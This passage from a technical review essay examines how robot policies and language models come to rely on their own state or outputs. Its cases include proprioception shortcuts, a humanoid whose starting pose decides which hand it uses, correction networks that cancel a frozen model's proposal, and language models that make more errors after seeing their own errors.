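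Some of the conflict disappears once we separate the inputs a trained policy depends on from the inputs it needs. *ViewPACT* (Tu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested policies on LIBERO with proprioception, with proprioception set to zero after training, and after training without it. In the table, ACT is a network that predicts chunks of actions, and the other two are diffusion policies.

| Policy | With proprioception | Set to zero after training | Trained without it |
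|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 64.6% | 19.3% | 67.8% |
| Diffusion policy, U-Net | 65.1% | 1.6% | 50.5% |
| Diffusion policy, transformer | 52.7% | 0.9% | 45.0% |

ACT depended heavily on proprioception when trained with it, but did slightly better when trained without it. The two diffusion policies benefited from proprioception, though far less than the zeroing test suggests. When the transformer version used image features from DINO, a pretrained vision network, training without proprioception lowered its score by only 0.6 points. This fits the idea that proprioception matters most when the image encoder is weak. π0.5 scored 96.6% with proprioception and 96.5% with it zeroed, in line with its small response to false readings in LIBERO-RIG.

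In *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?* (2026), Zhao, Chen and colleagues give the best evidence for keeping proprioceptive input. They trained π0.5 on 45 simulated kitchen tasks without proprioception and with five methods of supplying it. Average success was 54.6% without it and between 55.7% and 57.7% with it. Only the largest gain, from writing the readings into the text prompt, was clearly more than chance. The best method also differed between picking up objects, opening doors and drawers, and turning knobs.

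Giving the model a short history of readings made a larger difference. On tasks with two or three stages, one version succeeded in 28.2% of runs with the current reading alone and in 39.0% with the last eight. When the researchers replaced those eight readings with eight copies of the current one, success was only 30.8%, so the benefit came from how the readings changed over time. Much longer histories made the policies worse. All of these tests were in simulation, mostly with one training run per version.

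These gains are compatible with the failures in the pen task. Zhao, Chen and colleagues tested their policies on new runs of the tasks they had trained on, whereas the pen experiment moved the table to heights not in the training data. Proprioception can therefore improve performance slightly in familiar positions but make it much worse elsewhere.

One compromise is to hide the position reading at random during training. The standard fine-tuning recipe for GR00T, a robot model from NVIDIA, drops the reading often so that the policy relies more on vision, according to NVIDIA's *A vision-language-action policy adapted on LIBERO Spatial*. There is no settled rate, and *Residual Modeling Closes the Regression and Generative Policy Gap in Robot Learning* (2026) used probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for the same model on three benchmarks. In the eight simulated tasks of Lu and colleagues, random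 masking averaged 73.3%, about the same as using images alone, although it beat their own method in one task.

Another option is to keep the information but change its frame of reference. Alvarez, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *When Absolute State Fails*, tested this on a robot that slides along two rails behind shop shelves, where it has to pick up fallen bottles and stand them upright. They trained each policy on 2,500 demonstrations, about 70 hours in all. The absolute version received the rail positions as measured and output target positions. The episode-relative version subtracted the position at the start of the run, s₀, from both:

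s′ₜ = sₜ − s₀ and a′ₜ = aₜ − s₀

The policy receives 3 cm whether the robot moves from 140 cm to 143 cm or from 95 cm to 98 cm. A third version received no rail positions, and it output movements relative to the current position. All three still received the arm's joint angles.

| Version | Familiar positions | New positions and bottles | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 5% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Episode-relative | 50% | 25% | 37.5% |
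| No rail positions | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The absolute policy moved so dangerously in new positions that the researchers stopped the test and scored it zero. This failure can't be attributed to the input alone, because the policy's outputs were also absolute, and absolute outputs had also failed in the pen task. The episode-relative policy beat the one without rail positions by a wide margin in familiar positions but by only five points in new ones. The sideways rail hardly moved during a run, so subtracting its starting position was almost the same as removing its position from the input.

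Subtracting the starting position also removes a cue that can mislead a policy in other ways. For example, *Policy-Induced Hand Priors in Humanoid Dual-Arm Manipulation* (2026) examines how a humanoid robot's starting pose may influence which hand the policy uses. But Alvarez and colleagues warn that simple subtraction might not work for rotating joints because the effect of a turn depends on where it starts, which is also why relative joint angles failed in the pen task.

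Other researchers keep only some of the readings. *PALM* (2026) drops the gripper's horizontal coordinates, which the policy can infer from the images, but keeps its height. That would keep the reading that caused the failure when the table moved. Which readings to drop therefore depends on which positions will change in use.

*GeoProp* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) instead connects the reading to the images by calculating where the gripper appears in the camera picture and giving the policy the visual features at that point. This raised a diffusion policy's success by 8.7% across 63 simulated tasks and π0's by 4.0% on a smaller set.

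None of these studies compares all three remedies under the same change of position. Lu and colleagues tested removal and rebalancing with objects in new places, while Alvarez and colleagues tested removal and a relative encoding. The shifted-height test would be easy to add to either comparison, since it needs only a known change in position and a matching correction to the reading.

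## A humanoid robot whose starting pose decides which hand it uses

In *Policy-Induced Hand Priors in Humanoid Dual-Arm Manipulation*, Jung and Park found that a two-armed robot's starting pose can determine which hand it reaches with, even when the object is on the other side. They used a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with seven joints in each arm. The robot had to pick up an apple on its left or right, put it on a plate, let go and raise its arm.

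They trained the policies by fine-tuning GR00T N1.5, a vision-language-action model. According to NVIDIA's *GR00T N1.5* (2025), one network encodes the images and the instruction, and a second network combines the result with the robot's state to produce movements. The joint readings therefore reach the second network without going through the first.

### Starting poses that gave away the side

The first dataset had 306 demonstrations and two starting poses. The robot started in one pose when the apple was on the left or in the centre, and in the other when it was on the right or in the centre. Whenever the apple was clearly on one side, the pose indicated which side. A policy could therefore match the demonstrator's choice of hand without finding the apple in the images. In early rollouts, the policy tended to choose its hand based on the starting pose.

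The success rate alone would not show this, because a run counted as a success whichever hand the robot used, and a robot that reaches across its body for the apple can still get it onto the plate.

### Measuring a hand preference

Jung and Park therefore built a score from the policy's first 120 control steps. For each joint, they take the difference between the position the policy commands and the joint's current position. They divide this by the joint's typical variation, so that joints with large movements don't dominate. Combining the joints of one arm and hand, and averaging over the 120 steps, gives an activity level for each side, A_R for the right and A_L for the left. The hand score is

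H = (A_R − A_L) / (A_R + A_L)

H ranges from −1 (only the left side moves) to +1 (only the right side moves). For example, activity levels of 1.4 on the right and 0.6 on the left give H = (1.4 − 0.6) / (1.4 + 0.6) = +0.40.

A positive score is appropriate if the apple is on the right, so the next step separates the policy's fixed preference from its response to the apple. Let μ_left be the average score over runs with the apple on the left, and μ_right the average with the apple on the right. Then

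residual bias = (μ_left + μ_right) / 2

target response = (μ_right − μ_left) / 2

A policy that averages +0.30 with the apple on the left and +0.50 with it on the right has a bias of 0.40 and a response of 0.10. The apple's position affects the policy's movements, but too little to change which arm moves more. A policy that averages −0.40 and +0.40 has no bias and a response of 0.40. In general, μ_left is the bias minus the response, so whenever a right-hand bias exceeds the response, the right arm moves more even when the apple is on the left.

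The score measures movement, which is only a rough guide to the choice of hand. A score near zero can mean that both arms are moving equally or that neither is moving much. An arm that starts in an awkward position may also have to move further, whichever hand the policy later uses. For their main experiment, Jung and Park counted how often the robot tried to use each hand.

### Exchanging two joint angles

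The policy in this experiment received images from a high camera and a camera on each wrist. When the robot started in one pose, which we'll call the biased pose, it usually reached for apples on the left with its right hand. It never did this when it started in another pose, the neutral pose, although its arms were in broadly similar positions in both poses.

The right arm's joints 3 and 5 differed between the two poses by 1.27 and 1.39 radians (about 73 and 80 degrees). No other joint in that arm differed by more than 0.39 radians (about 22 degrees). *Energy-Efficient Arm Reaching for a Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Deniz, Vega and colleagues, 2026) lists the joints of the G1's left arm in order from the shoulder. If the right arm uses the same order, joint 3 is the elbow and joint 5 tilts the hand up and down.

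Jung and Park swapped these two angles between the poses and left every other joint unchanged. As a control, they instead swapped joints 0 and 6, at the shoulder and the wrist. The table shows how often the robot tried to use its right hand when the apple was on the left.

| Starting pose | Joints exchanged | Right-hand attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Biased | none | 7 of 8 |
| Biased | 3 | 3 of 10 |
| Biased | 3 and 5 | 0 of 4 |
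| Biased | 0 and 6 (control) | 9 of 9 |
| Neutral | none | 0 of 12 |
| Neutral | 3 and 5 | 7 of 7 |
| Neutral | 0 and 6 (control) | 0 of 12 |

Swapping two joint angles between the poses was enough to remove the wrong preference from one and create it in the other. The samples are small and unequal, but these changes are unlikely to be due to chance. If the swap had no effect, a drop from 7 of 8 to 0 of 4 would happen about once in 100 times, and a rise from 0 of 12 to 7 of 7 about once in 50,000.

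The control is weaker than it looks, because joints 0 and 6 differed so little between the poses that exchanging them hardly moved the arm. The control therefore can't rule out that any large change to the arm would have altered the choice of hand. The reverse exchange is better evidence against that possibility, because a large but irrelevant disturbance might make the robot clumsy or erratic but would be unlikely to make it use its right hand in all seven runs.

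A similar exchange had mixed results in two other policies, which had the opposite fault at a different pose. They sometimes reached with the left hand for apples on the right. Exchanging only the right arm's joints 3 and 5 would have produced a physically impossible pose, so Jung and Park also exchanged two joints of the left arm. Left-hand attempts fell from 11 of 13 to 1 of 9 in one policy and from 4 of 14 to 0 of 12 in the other, though the second drop could be chance. The reverse exchange did not reliably create the fault. Left-hand attempts stayed at zero in one policy and went from 2 of 7 to 4 of 10 in the other.

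### Why moving the arm is better evidence than hiding a camera

Jung and Park both moved the arm and blanked out cameras. Moving the arm creates a situation that could really occur, in which the joint readings agree with the images. Blanking out a camera gives the policy an unfamiliar input, and any change in behaviour may just be a reaction to that, so they treat the camera results only as a measure of how sensitive the policy is to each image.

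They masked the wrist cameras of the same policy at the biased pose. With all cameras working, it tried to use its right hand for 97.1% of apples on the left. Masking the left wrist camera lowered this to 88.2%, and masking the right one lowered it to 40.5%. The success rate stayed about the same when they masked either camera alone but fell to 20% when they masked both.

The right wrist camera therefore strengthened the wrong preference but did not fully explain it. The camera's view depends on the arm's pose, so masking it may have removed a cue about the robot's own pose as well as information about the apple.

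The effect of masking was easy to miss in the policy's raw output, which consists of target angles for the joints. Suppose a joint is at 1.00 radian, and masking a camera changes its target from 1.05 to 1.02. The target changes by only 3%, but the movement shrinks by 60%, from 0.05 to 0.02 radians. Jung and Park measured the change as a cosine distance, which is zero when two outputs have the same direction. The distance was 0.002 to 0.008 for the targets but 0.04 to 0.16 for the movements.

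Moving the arm changes the joint readings and the camera images together, so the exchange shows that the policy responded to the arm's pose but not how it detected that pose. The false height reading in the pen task isolated one input, but it also gave the policy a reading that disagreed with its images.

### Pairing every pose with both sides

To break the link between the starting pose and the apple's position, Jung and Park recorded a new dataset with eight starting poses. For each pose, they collected 19 demonstrations with the apple on the left and 19 with it on the right, 304 in all. The new dataset was about the same size as the old one, so extra data can't explain the improvement. They trained policies on each dataset and compared them from six starting poses, with 20 runs per pose.

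| Cameras | Two poses, each tied to a side | Eight poses, each with both sides |
|---|---|---|
| High camera only | 5.8% | 63.3% |
| High and wrist cameras | 14.2% | 72.5% |

The comparison can't separate the effect of the pairing from that of the greater variety, because both changed at once. With apples equally often on each side, a policy that chose its hand purely by the starting pose would still pick the nearer hand about half the time. The old policies' success rate of 5.8% therefore suggests that they often failed at the rest of the task too, perhaps because most of the test poses were unfamiliar.

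In theory, the pairing should matter. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, study shortcuts that arise when a large dataset combines smaller ones, each with its own camera angle and tasks. They fine-tuned π0 on one instruction filmed from one viewpoint and a second filmed from another. When they gave the robot the second instruction from the first viewpoint, it carried out the first instruction.

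Xing and colleagues measure such a link by normalised mutual information, 2I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v)). Here u is something that matters for the task and v is something that doesn't. I is the number of bits that one reveals about the other, and H is the number of bits needed to specify each. For the robot, let u be the apple's side and v the starting pose, and ignore the apples in the centre:

- With two poses, one for each side, the pose reveals 1 bit, and the measure is 2 × 1 / (1 + 1) = 1.
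- With eight poses, four for each side, it is 2 × 1 / (1 + 3) = 0.5.
- With eight poses that each occur equally often with both sides, the pose reveals nothing and the measure is 0.

In the second case the measure has halved, but the pose still predicts the side every time. Adding poses without mixing the sides would require the network to associate more poses with each side. This would make the shortcut harder to learn, but it would still work on every recording. Xing and colleagues therefore recommend both more variety and independence between the factors.

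Success also depended on which starting poses the demonstrations covered. The policy with only the high camera still succeeded in 6 of 20 runs (30%) from one pose taken from a real robot's recordings. Jung and Park added demonstrations from two new poses, one on either side of the weak pose along the main direction in which the starting poses varied. Success from the weak pose then rose to 15 of 20 runs (75%).

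### A bias that survived the repair

The paper lists the policy in the joint exchange as trained on the new dataset, so it preferred the wrong hand at the biased pose even though each starting pose in its training data appeared equally often with both sides. The old pairing would not explain the pattern anyway. The biased pose came from an old demonstration with the apple on the right, and the neutral pose was the average of the starting poses in all such demonstrations. A policy that had learned the old pairing should therefore have used its right hand from both poses.

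The exchange thus meets most of the test for a self-referential shortcut. The apple's position and the appropriate hand stayed the same, but the policy's choice of hand changed with its own pose. It remains unproven that the policy learned this from a correlation in its training data.

One possible source of the bias is the rest of each demonstration, though Jung and Park did not test this. Once the demonstrator begins to reach with the right hand, the right arm is bent in a characteristic way, and the correct action is to keep using that hand. If the biased starting pose resembles the middle of such a reach, the policy may continue the reach. Pairing the starting poses with both sides would not remove this correlation between arm pose and hand, because it arises after the start.

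Averages over many poses can hide a fault like this. Adding the wrist cameras raised average success across 17 starting poses from 61.5% to 76.8%, but at the biased pose it lowered success from 85% to 60% and raised the right-hand bias from 0.12 to 0.25.

Something similar happened when Jung and Park added recordings of seven real-robot tasks to the training data. The simulated apple task then made up only 9.4% of the data, and overall success fell from 61.5% to 40.3%. Raising the apple task's share to 45.5% brought overall success back to 61.5%, but success at the biased pose stayed at 20%. At that pose, the robot hesitated between its hands less often and instead reached across with the wrong one.

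### Changed starting poses on other robots

All these results come from one simulated task, one robot and one family of policies. NVIDIA tested GR00T N1.5 on a real G1 after training it on 1,000 demonstrations, with the target fruit equally likely to be nearer either hand. The model succeeded in 98.8% of runs, so it can handle objects on both sides, but NVIDIA reports no results for altered starting poses.

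Many one-armed policies also do badly from unfamiliar starting poses. On *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), a benchmark that alters standard simulated tasks, the model OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 31.9% of runs with a changed starting pose and 93.3% with a changed background. The size of the drop varies by model. In results that *ΔWAM* (2026) compiles for the same benchmark, changed starting poses lowered the success rate of π0-FAST, a variant of π0, from 85.5% to 21.6%, but X-VLA's only from 98.1% to 89.7%. X-VLA's absolute outputs may help, since the same target position is right wherever the arm starts. Because an unfamiliar pose can cause failures in other ways, none of these figures is enough to show a shortcut.

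Another remedy is to move the arm to a familiar pose before the policy takes over. *Retrieve to Act* (Pham, Dao and colleagues, 2026) uses a diffusion model to generate a starting pose like those in the demonstrations, and a fixed movement to bring the arm there. A second component then corrects the policy's movements using similar ones from the demonstrations. When the starting pose was changed on LIBERO-Plus, the full system raised the success rate of a newer model, GR00T N1.7, from 45.8% to 94.9%. In a separate comparison, leaving out the initial movement cut success from 87.5% to 49.9%. On a real robot that had to put a banana in a pot, changing the starting pose cut the model's success on its own from 60% to 30%, while the full system scored 80% with or without the change.

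This remedy works only if the familiar poses are harmless, but in Jung and Park's first dataset they revealed which side the apple was on. Pham and colleagues' pose generator receives the instruction but no camera images, so it could not have identified which of the two poses matched the apple's side. Moving the arm to either one might have determined which hand the robot used.

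## A correction module that copies the action it should correct

A policy's own state can also include an action it has proposed but not carried out. This matters when engineers add a second network to correct the first. Guo and colleagues argue that the second network should not receive the proposed action, because it will learn to cancel the proposal and substitute its own.

### Learning from takeovers

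Guo and colleagues start from a large robot model, such as π0.5, that can do most of a task but misses by a few millimetres at the end, for example when plugging something into a socket. Retraining the model for every site would be slow, so they freeze its weights and add a small correction network. An operator watches the robot and takes over when something goes wrong. During a takeover the robot follows the operator, but the frozen model still computes the action it would have taken. The correction network learns the difference between the operator's action and the model's. When the robot acts alone again, it carries out the frozen model's action plus the correction.

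The correction network's training label is h − b, where h is the operator's action and b is the frozen model's proposal. If the operator moves a joint to position 0.50 and the frozen model proposes 0.46, the network should output 0.50 − 0.46 = 0.04.

A small correction should be easier to learn than a whole action. *Dejavu* (2025), which also adds a small network to a frozen robot model, supports this. The network did better when it learned a correction than when it predicted the whole action without using the frozen model's proposal.

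### The theorem and its proof

Let x be the camera images and the robot's joint positions, and let c(b, x) be the output of a correction network. Behavioural cloning instead trains a policy f(b, x) to predict the operator's whole action. The theorem is that both problems have the same lowest achievable training error, and that c is optimal for the correction problem exactly when b + c is optimal for behavioural cloning.

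The proof takes three steps:

1. The correction network's error on a recorded example is c(b, x) − (h − b).
2. Rearranging gives (b + c(b, x)) − h, which is the error of a cloned policy that outputs b + c(b, x).
3. Because b is an input, every correction network c has a matching cloned policy f = b + c, and every cloned policy f has a matching correction network c = f − b. Matching pairs have the same error on every example, so the best solutions also match.

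In the example, a correction of 0.03 is 0.01 too low. The matching cloned policy outputs 0.46 + 0.03 = 0.49, which is also 0.01 too low.

The correction network can therefore estimate the operator's action from the images and subtract the proposal. When the robot adds this correction to the proposal, the proposal cancels out. The joint would go to 0.50 whether the frozen model had proposed 0.46 or 0.30. The robot would then depend entirely on a small network, trained on a few takeovers, in the situations where a much larger model had failed.

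Statisticians use the same identity. *Repeated measures ASCA+ for analysis of longitudinal intervention studies* notes that analysing patients' changes from baseline, with the baseline measurement as an explanatory variable, is equivalent to a standard analysis of the later measurements.

### What more data can and cannot remove

Guo and colleagues call this causal confusion, a disputed diagnosis, and group it with the copycat problem. But they point out that a brake light is only correlated with the driver's action, so recordings where the light is on but the road is empty weaken the correlation. In contrast, the proposal b is part of the label h − b in every recording, so they conclude that no amount of data removes the shortcut.

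More data can make the equivalence harmless, though it can't remove it. With unlimited data and a capable enough network, both the cloned policy and the corrected robot would act as the operator does. Cancelling the proposal is not a fault in itself. If the proposal changes from 0.46 to 0.40 while the scene stays the same, the right correction changes from 0.04 to 0.10. Cancellation alone therefore doesn't meet the definition of a self-referential shortcut.

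The theorem also doesn't show that the network will discard the frozen model's knowledge. The cloned policy in the theorem also receives the proposal, so it can use the proposal as a good first guess. For example, a policy that adds 0.04 to the proposal is just as much a cloned policy as one that goes to 0.50.

The rule the network learns depends on the takeovers. Suppose the socket is at 0.50 in all of them, and the frozen model proposes 0.44, 0.46 and 0.48. The correction "0.50 minus the proposal" fits all three exactly, while a constant correction of 0.04 fits only one. If the socket then moves to 0.70 and the model proposes 0.66, the first rule sends the joint back to 0.50, but the constant correction takes it to 0.70. Withholding the proposal makes the first rule harder to learn, and recording takeovers with the socket in several places would rule it out.

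### Working out the proposal from the images

The frozen model computes its proposal b from the images, the robot's state and the instruction. If the correction network receives the same information x, and b is a fixed function g(x), the proof works even without b as an input. The matching cloned policy is g(x) + c(x). A sufficiently powerful network could calculate the proposal itself and cancel it. The benefit of leaving b out of the input must therefore come from the network's limited capacity, scarce data or information the network lacks.

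All three limits probably apply here. The correction network consists of a frozen image encoder, a few small layers that combine the camera views, and a two-layer output network. It is unlikely to learn to reproduce π0.5 from a few hours of takeovers. It also doesn't receive the instruction.

Even the current images and the instruction would not fully determine the proposal, because models like π0.5 generate actions in chunks, starting from random noise. *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a related model, π0.6, that generates 50 actions at a time. The robot may carry out the first 20 before the model processes new images, so an action can depend on images up to 0.4 seconds old.

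Withholding the proposal can also make corrections less accurate. Suppose the right position is 0.50 and the frozen model randomly proposes 0.44 or 0.48. A network that receives the proposal can add 0.06 or 0.02, respectively. Without the proposal, the best single correction under squared error is 0.04, which takes the joint to 0.48 or 0.52. With unlimited data, withholding the proposal can therefore worsen the fit but not improve it. It helps only if the network would otherwise learn a worse rule.

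The theorem also omits the penalty on large corrections, λ‖c‖², that Guo and colleagues include in their loss. In the matching cloning problem, this would penalise actions far from the frozen model's proposal, which ordinary cloning doesn't do. Even without a penalty, two problems with the same best solutions can produce different trained networks. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) argues that image classifiers can represent the same functions whether they learn them directly or learn their difference from the input, but that one way may be easier to train.

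### The remedy

Guo and colleagues give the correction network the images, the joint positions, the time step and the length of the proposed movement, but not the proposed action. The length still narrows down the proposal. If a robot had a single joint at 0.40, a length of 0.06 would mean that the proposal was either 0.46 or 0.34. With several joints, many different movements have the same length, so the network can't work out the proposal from the length alone and subtract it.

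They also change the label, because operators often slow down near the target and the robot would otherwise learn to do the same. The new label keeps the operator's path but uses the frozen model's pace. If the model would have moved 3 cm and the operator moved in steps of 1 cm, the label is based on the point 3 cm along the operator's path.

When the operator doesn't intervene, the network uses its own output as the label, while the penalty pulls unneeded corrections towards zero. Training continues after each takeover, so the operator can see improvements within hours.

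### Socket insertion and other results

The main test on a real robot was inserting three kinds of plug into a power strip, with ten attempts per plug. The researchers first trained π0.5 on five hours of demonstrations. Each of the other methods then used two hours of human work.

| Method | USB | Two-pin | Three-pin | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 0% | 10% | 20% | 10.0% |
| π0.5 with HG-DAgger | 10% | 10% | 40% | 20.0% |
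| HIL-SERL | 0% | 10% | 0% | 3.3% |
| π0.5 with the correction network | 40% | 50% | 70% | 53.3% |

HG-DAgger is a version of DAgger in which the operator decides when to take over. It adds the takeovers to the training data and retrains the whole model. HIL-SERL trains a small policy by reinforcement learning, using human demonstrations and corrections.

The correction network succeeded in 16 of 30 attempts, compared with 3 for π0.5 alone, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. But these comparisons don't show that withholding the proposal caused the improvement. HIL-SERL also failed to learn an Ethernet-plug task in tests by Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, who attribute the failure to the difficulty of learning from a single reward after hundreds of steps.

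*TRANSIC* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier correction network that did receive the proposal, also beat HG-DAgger, averaging about 81% success on four furniture-assembly tasks against about 43%. Its training label was the change in the robot's position during an intervention. That label did not include the proposal, so the theorem doesn't apply here.

For their simulations, Guo and colleagues chose tasks on which π0.5 did especially badly from LIBERO-Plus and BEHAVIOR-1K, a benchmark of household activities. Their approach raised success rates by 19 to 36 percentage points for three kinds of model. One was GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model. They couldn't fit it with a correction network, so they added a description of each takeover to its prompt, including the action the model had proposed. Its success rate at putting a mug in a microwave rose from 94.8% to 99.6%. Receiving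 its own proposal therefore didn't prevent the model from improving, although this method doesn't train a network on the difference h − b.

### What the ablation shows

Only one experiment tests the missing input directly. It comes from a competition task in which a robot attaches a soft thermal pad to a target area. The approach won the competition, but Guo and colleagues had no time in the schedule to run these comparisons on the real robot, so they used simulation. A run succeeded if the pad overlapped the correct target before time ran out. Coverage is the area shared by the pad and the target, divided by the total area they cover together.

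| Version | Success | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 57.5% | 39.3% |
| Full method | 95.0% | 80.4% |
| Proposed action added to the input | 40.0% | 50.9% |
| Labels with the operator's own pace | 77.5% | 47.3% |
| No learned weighting of the cameras | 90.0% | 64.8% |

Adding the proposal cut success from 95.0% to 40.0%, below the rate for π0.5 alone. In many of the failures, the gripper hovered over the target and made small adjustments until time ran out. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the network learning the whole action instead of a correction.

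The drop from the full method is unlikely to be chance, but the drop below π0.5 alone is less certain. The paper reports ten trials per figure, which can't produce a rate of 57.5%. The percentages would fit 40 trials, perhaps ten at each of the task's four target positions. If so, there were 16 successes against 23 for π0.5 alone, a difference that could be chance.

Coverage complicates the explanation, because it was higher with the proposal as an input (50.9%) than with π0.5 alone (39.3%). An average that counted failed runs as zero could not exceed the 40% success rate, so the 50.9% probably includes only successful placements. If so, the network made the robot place the pad less often but more accurately, and the corrections had some use. The change of pace in the labels also affected coverage about as much as withholding the proposal did.

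The experiment shows that this network did worse with the extra input, but not why. Guo and colleagues did not vary the network's size or the number of takeovers to see whether the harm disappears with more capacity or data. They also did not compare it with a small network trained by plain cloning. Changing the proposal by 0.01 while keeping the scene the same would be a more direct test. If the correction changes by −0.01, the network is cancelling the proposal completely, and if the correction doesn't change, the network is not using the proposal.

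### Other networks that receive the proposal

In other imitation-trained correction networks, access to the proposed action can help or hurt, depending on the task. Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Compliant Residual DAgger*, let people nudge a robot by a handle while its policy kept running, then trained a correction network with and without the policy's proposed action as an input. With the proposed action, the robot flipped up books on a shelf in 100% of trials, compared with 75% without it. It fitted a belt onto two pulleys in only 25% of trials with the proposed action, compared with 70% without it.

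The training signal may matter as much as the input. In *When, Where, and What to Correct*, Singh, Caniot and colleagues (2026) trained one correction network to imitate human corrections and another to maximise task success. Both received the frozen policy's action. Across three precision tasks, the frozen policy succeeded in 12 of 36 trials, the imitating network in 11 and the reward-trained network in 27. The reward may not explain the whole difference, because the reward-trained network was also limited to correcting the arm in two or three directions. In *ForceRFT*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also got better results on three tasks when they added a reward to the imitation of human corrections.

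Results from reinforcement learning are also mixed on whether to include the proposal. In *Policy Decorator*, Yuan, Mu and colleagues (2024) found that their reward-trained correction networks usually did better without it. In the Ethernet task, Xu, Springenberg and colleagues found that a network learned faster and failed less often during training when it received the proposal, although a network without it eventually performed as well. Their network outputs a whole action and could simply repeat the proposal, so they replace the proposal with zeros in a random share of the training examples.

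## Language models that make more errors after seeing their own errors

A language model needs its own earlier words to continue a text, so engineers can't leave them out of its input the way they can leave a proposed action out of a correction network's input. Each token the model writes, a word or part of a word, is an action that becomes part of its input. By the end of a long answer, the model may have written most of its input itself.

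In the first stage of training, the model's input comes entirely from the training data, and training minimises −log π(x*ₜ | x*₁, …, x*ₜ₋₁) at each position t, where the stars mark tokens from the data. When the model generates text, its input includes the tokens it has already written, including any wrong ones. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) describes it as covariate shift, the same diagnosis that Spencer and colleagues give for cloned controllers.

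This concern dates back to at least 2015, when Ranzato and others proposed reinforcement learning as a remedy, as *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) notes. Researchers disagree about how much exposure bias matters. *Do SpeechLMs Hear Their Own Opinions?* (2026) cites one study that links it to hallucination in machine translation and another that questions how large it is in open-ended writing. In 2023, Zhang and others described hallucinations that "snowball", with one false statement leading to more.

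### Treating a guess as evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021), the work behind the idea of causal delusion, describes a fault that remains even if a model predicts its training data perfectly. In its simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally often in each. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records don't include what the expert knew.

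Let θ be the box with the prize and a the box that the expert opens. If the expert opens box 1, Bayes' rule gives

P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

This is correct, because the expert would not have opened box 1 otherwise. When the model has to choose instead, it has no information about the prize, so it picks at random. Suppose it picks box 1. Its input now contains "box 1", just as if the expert had chosen it, so the same formula assigns probability 1 to the prize being there, as it would have for box 2 if the model had picked that.

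The correct calculation treats the choice as an intervention. A random pick is equally likely wherever the prize is, so it reveals nothing:

P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = (½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × ½) = ½

Opening the box corrects the delusion here, but with noisier feedback the delusion can last a long time. The five-lever game that Vuorio and colleagues use comes from this paper, where each run lasted 20 rounds. When the model treated its own pulls as evidence, it settled on a wrong lever in two of three runs, pulling it 19 times in one and 14 times in the other. When it treated them as interventions, it pulled the best lever eight or nine times in the last ten rounds of all three runs.

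In text, the hidden fact can be anything the human writer knew or intended, such as the street named in a letter. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar example, in which a model guesses that "Maxwell" wrote a research paper and then treats the guess as fact. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible when the rest of the text makes the hidden facts clear, and large when the text is ambiguous.

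Their remedy is to let the model make its own choices during training while an informed expert supplies the right ones. DAgger collects labels in a similar way, but does so to cover situations missing from the recordings. More recordings can't remove the delusion, because they all show an expert who knew the answer. Douglas and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, repeatedly retraining a model on its own actions and their results also works, since the choices in that data were uninformed. The data must include the results, however. Ortega and colleagues warn that retraining on the model's text alone would only confirm its delusions.

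*Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) shows that a model's own answer can influence its next one even when the answer contains no information. Armstrong put a "yes" or "no" in the model's own turn, for example in reply to "Is chess a sport?", and then asked a different question about chess. In 22 open-weight models with thinking turned off, that one word shifted the second answer. Most of the shift depended on a single pattern of internal activity, and removing it left at most 17% of the effect.

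Such a shift isn't always a mistake. In the main tests, the model was prompted to answer as a randomly chosen adult in a survey, and a person's first answer is good evidence about their other opinions.

### A running sum with edited history

Ortega and colleagues' argument applies only when something is hidden from the model. Sinha and colleagues found that earlier mistakes can also harm a model that has all the information it needs. They gave models a dictionary that assigns a whole number from −99 to 99 to each of 100 common words. In each turn, the model received one word and had to add its value to a running total and reply with only the total. If "adult" is 84, "brain" is −45 and "coach" is −31, the correct replies are 84, 39 and 8.

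The experiments tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first word. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would take about 69 turns (ln 0.5 / ln 0.99) to make a mistake in half of its runs. Accuracy per turn also fell as the runs went on.

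The two likely reasons for the decline were that the model coped badly with long contexts, whatever they contained, and that its earlier mistakes made new ones more likely. To separate these, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, chose what share of them were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

When the history contains no errors, any drop in accuracy from the first turn to turn 100 must come from the long context. The models lost some accuracy, but larger models lost less. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which each have more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100.

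Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. It occurred even in the largest models, although increasing model size had solved the long-context problem.

The edits changed only the model's supposed earlier replies. The dictionary, the words and the amount that the next word should add all stayed the same. The experiment therefore meets the main requirement for a self-referential shortcut, although it doesn't show how training made the model depend on its earlier replies.

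### Thinking, forgetting and checking

Qwen3 models can also run in a "thinking" mode, in which they write out their reasoning before each answer. The software then deletes the reasoning from the history. In this mode, accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong.

Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to produce the right answer instead of the most likely continuation, and deleting the old reasoning may weaken the influence of earlier turns. Gemma 3 models prompted to reason step by step still made more errors after a history of errors, so written reasoning alone was not enough to prevent the effect.

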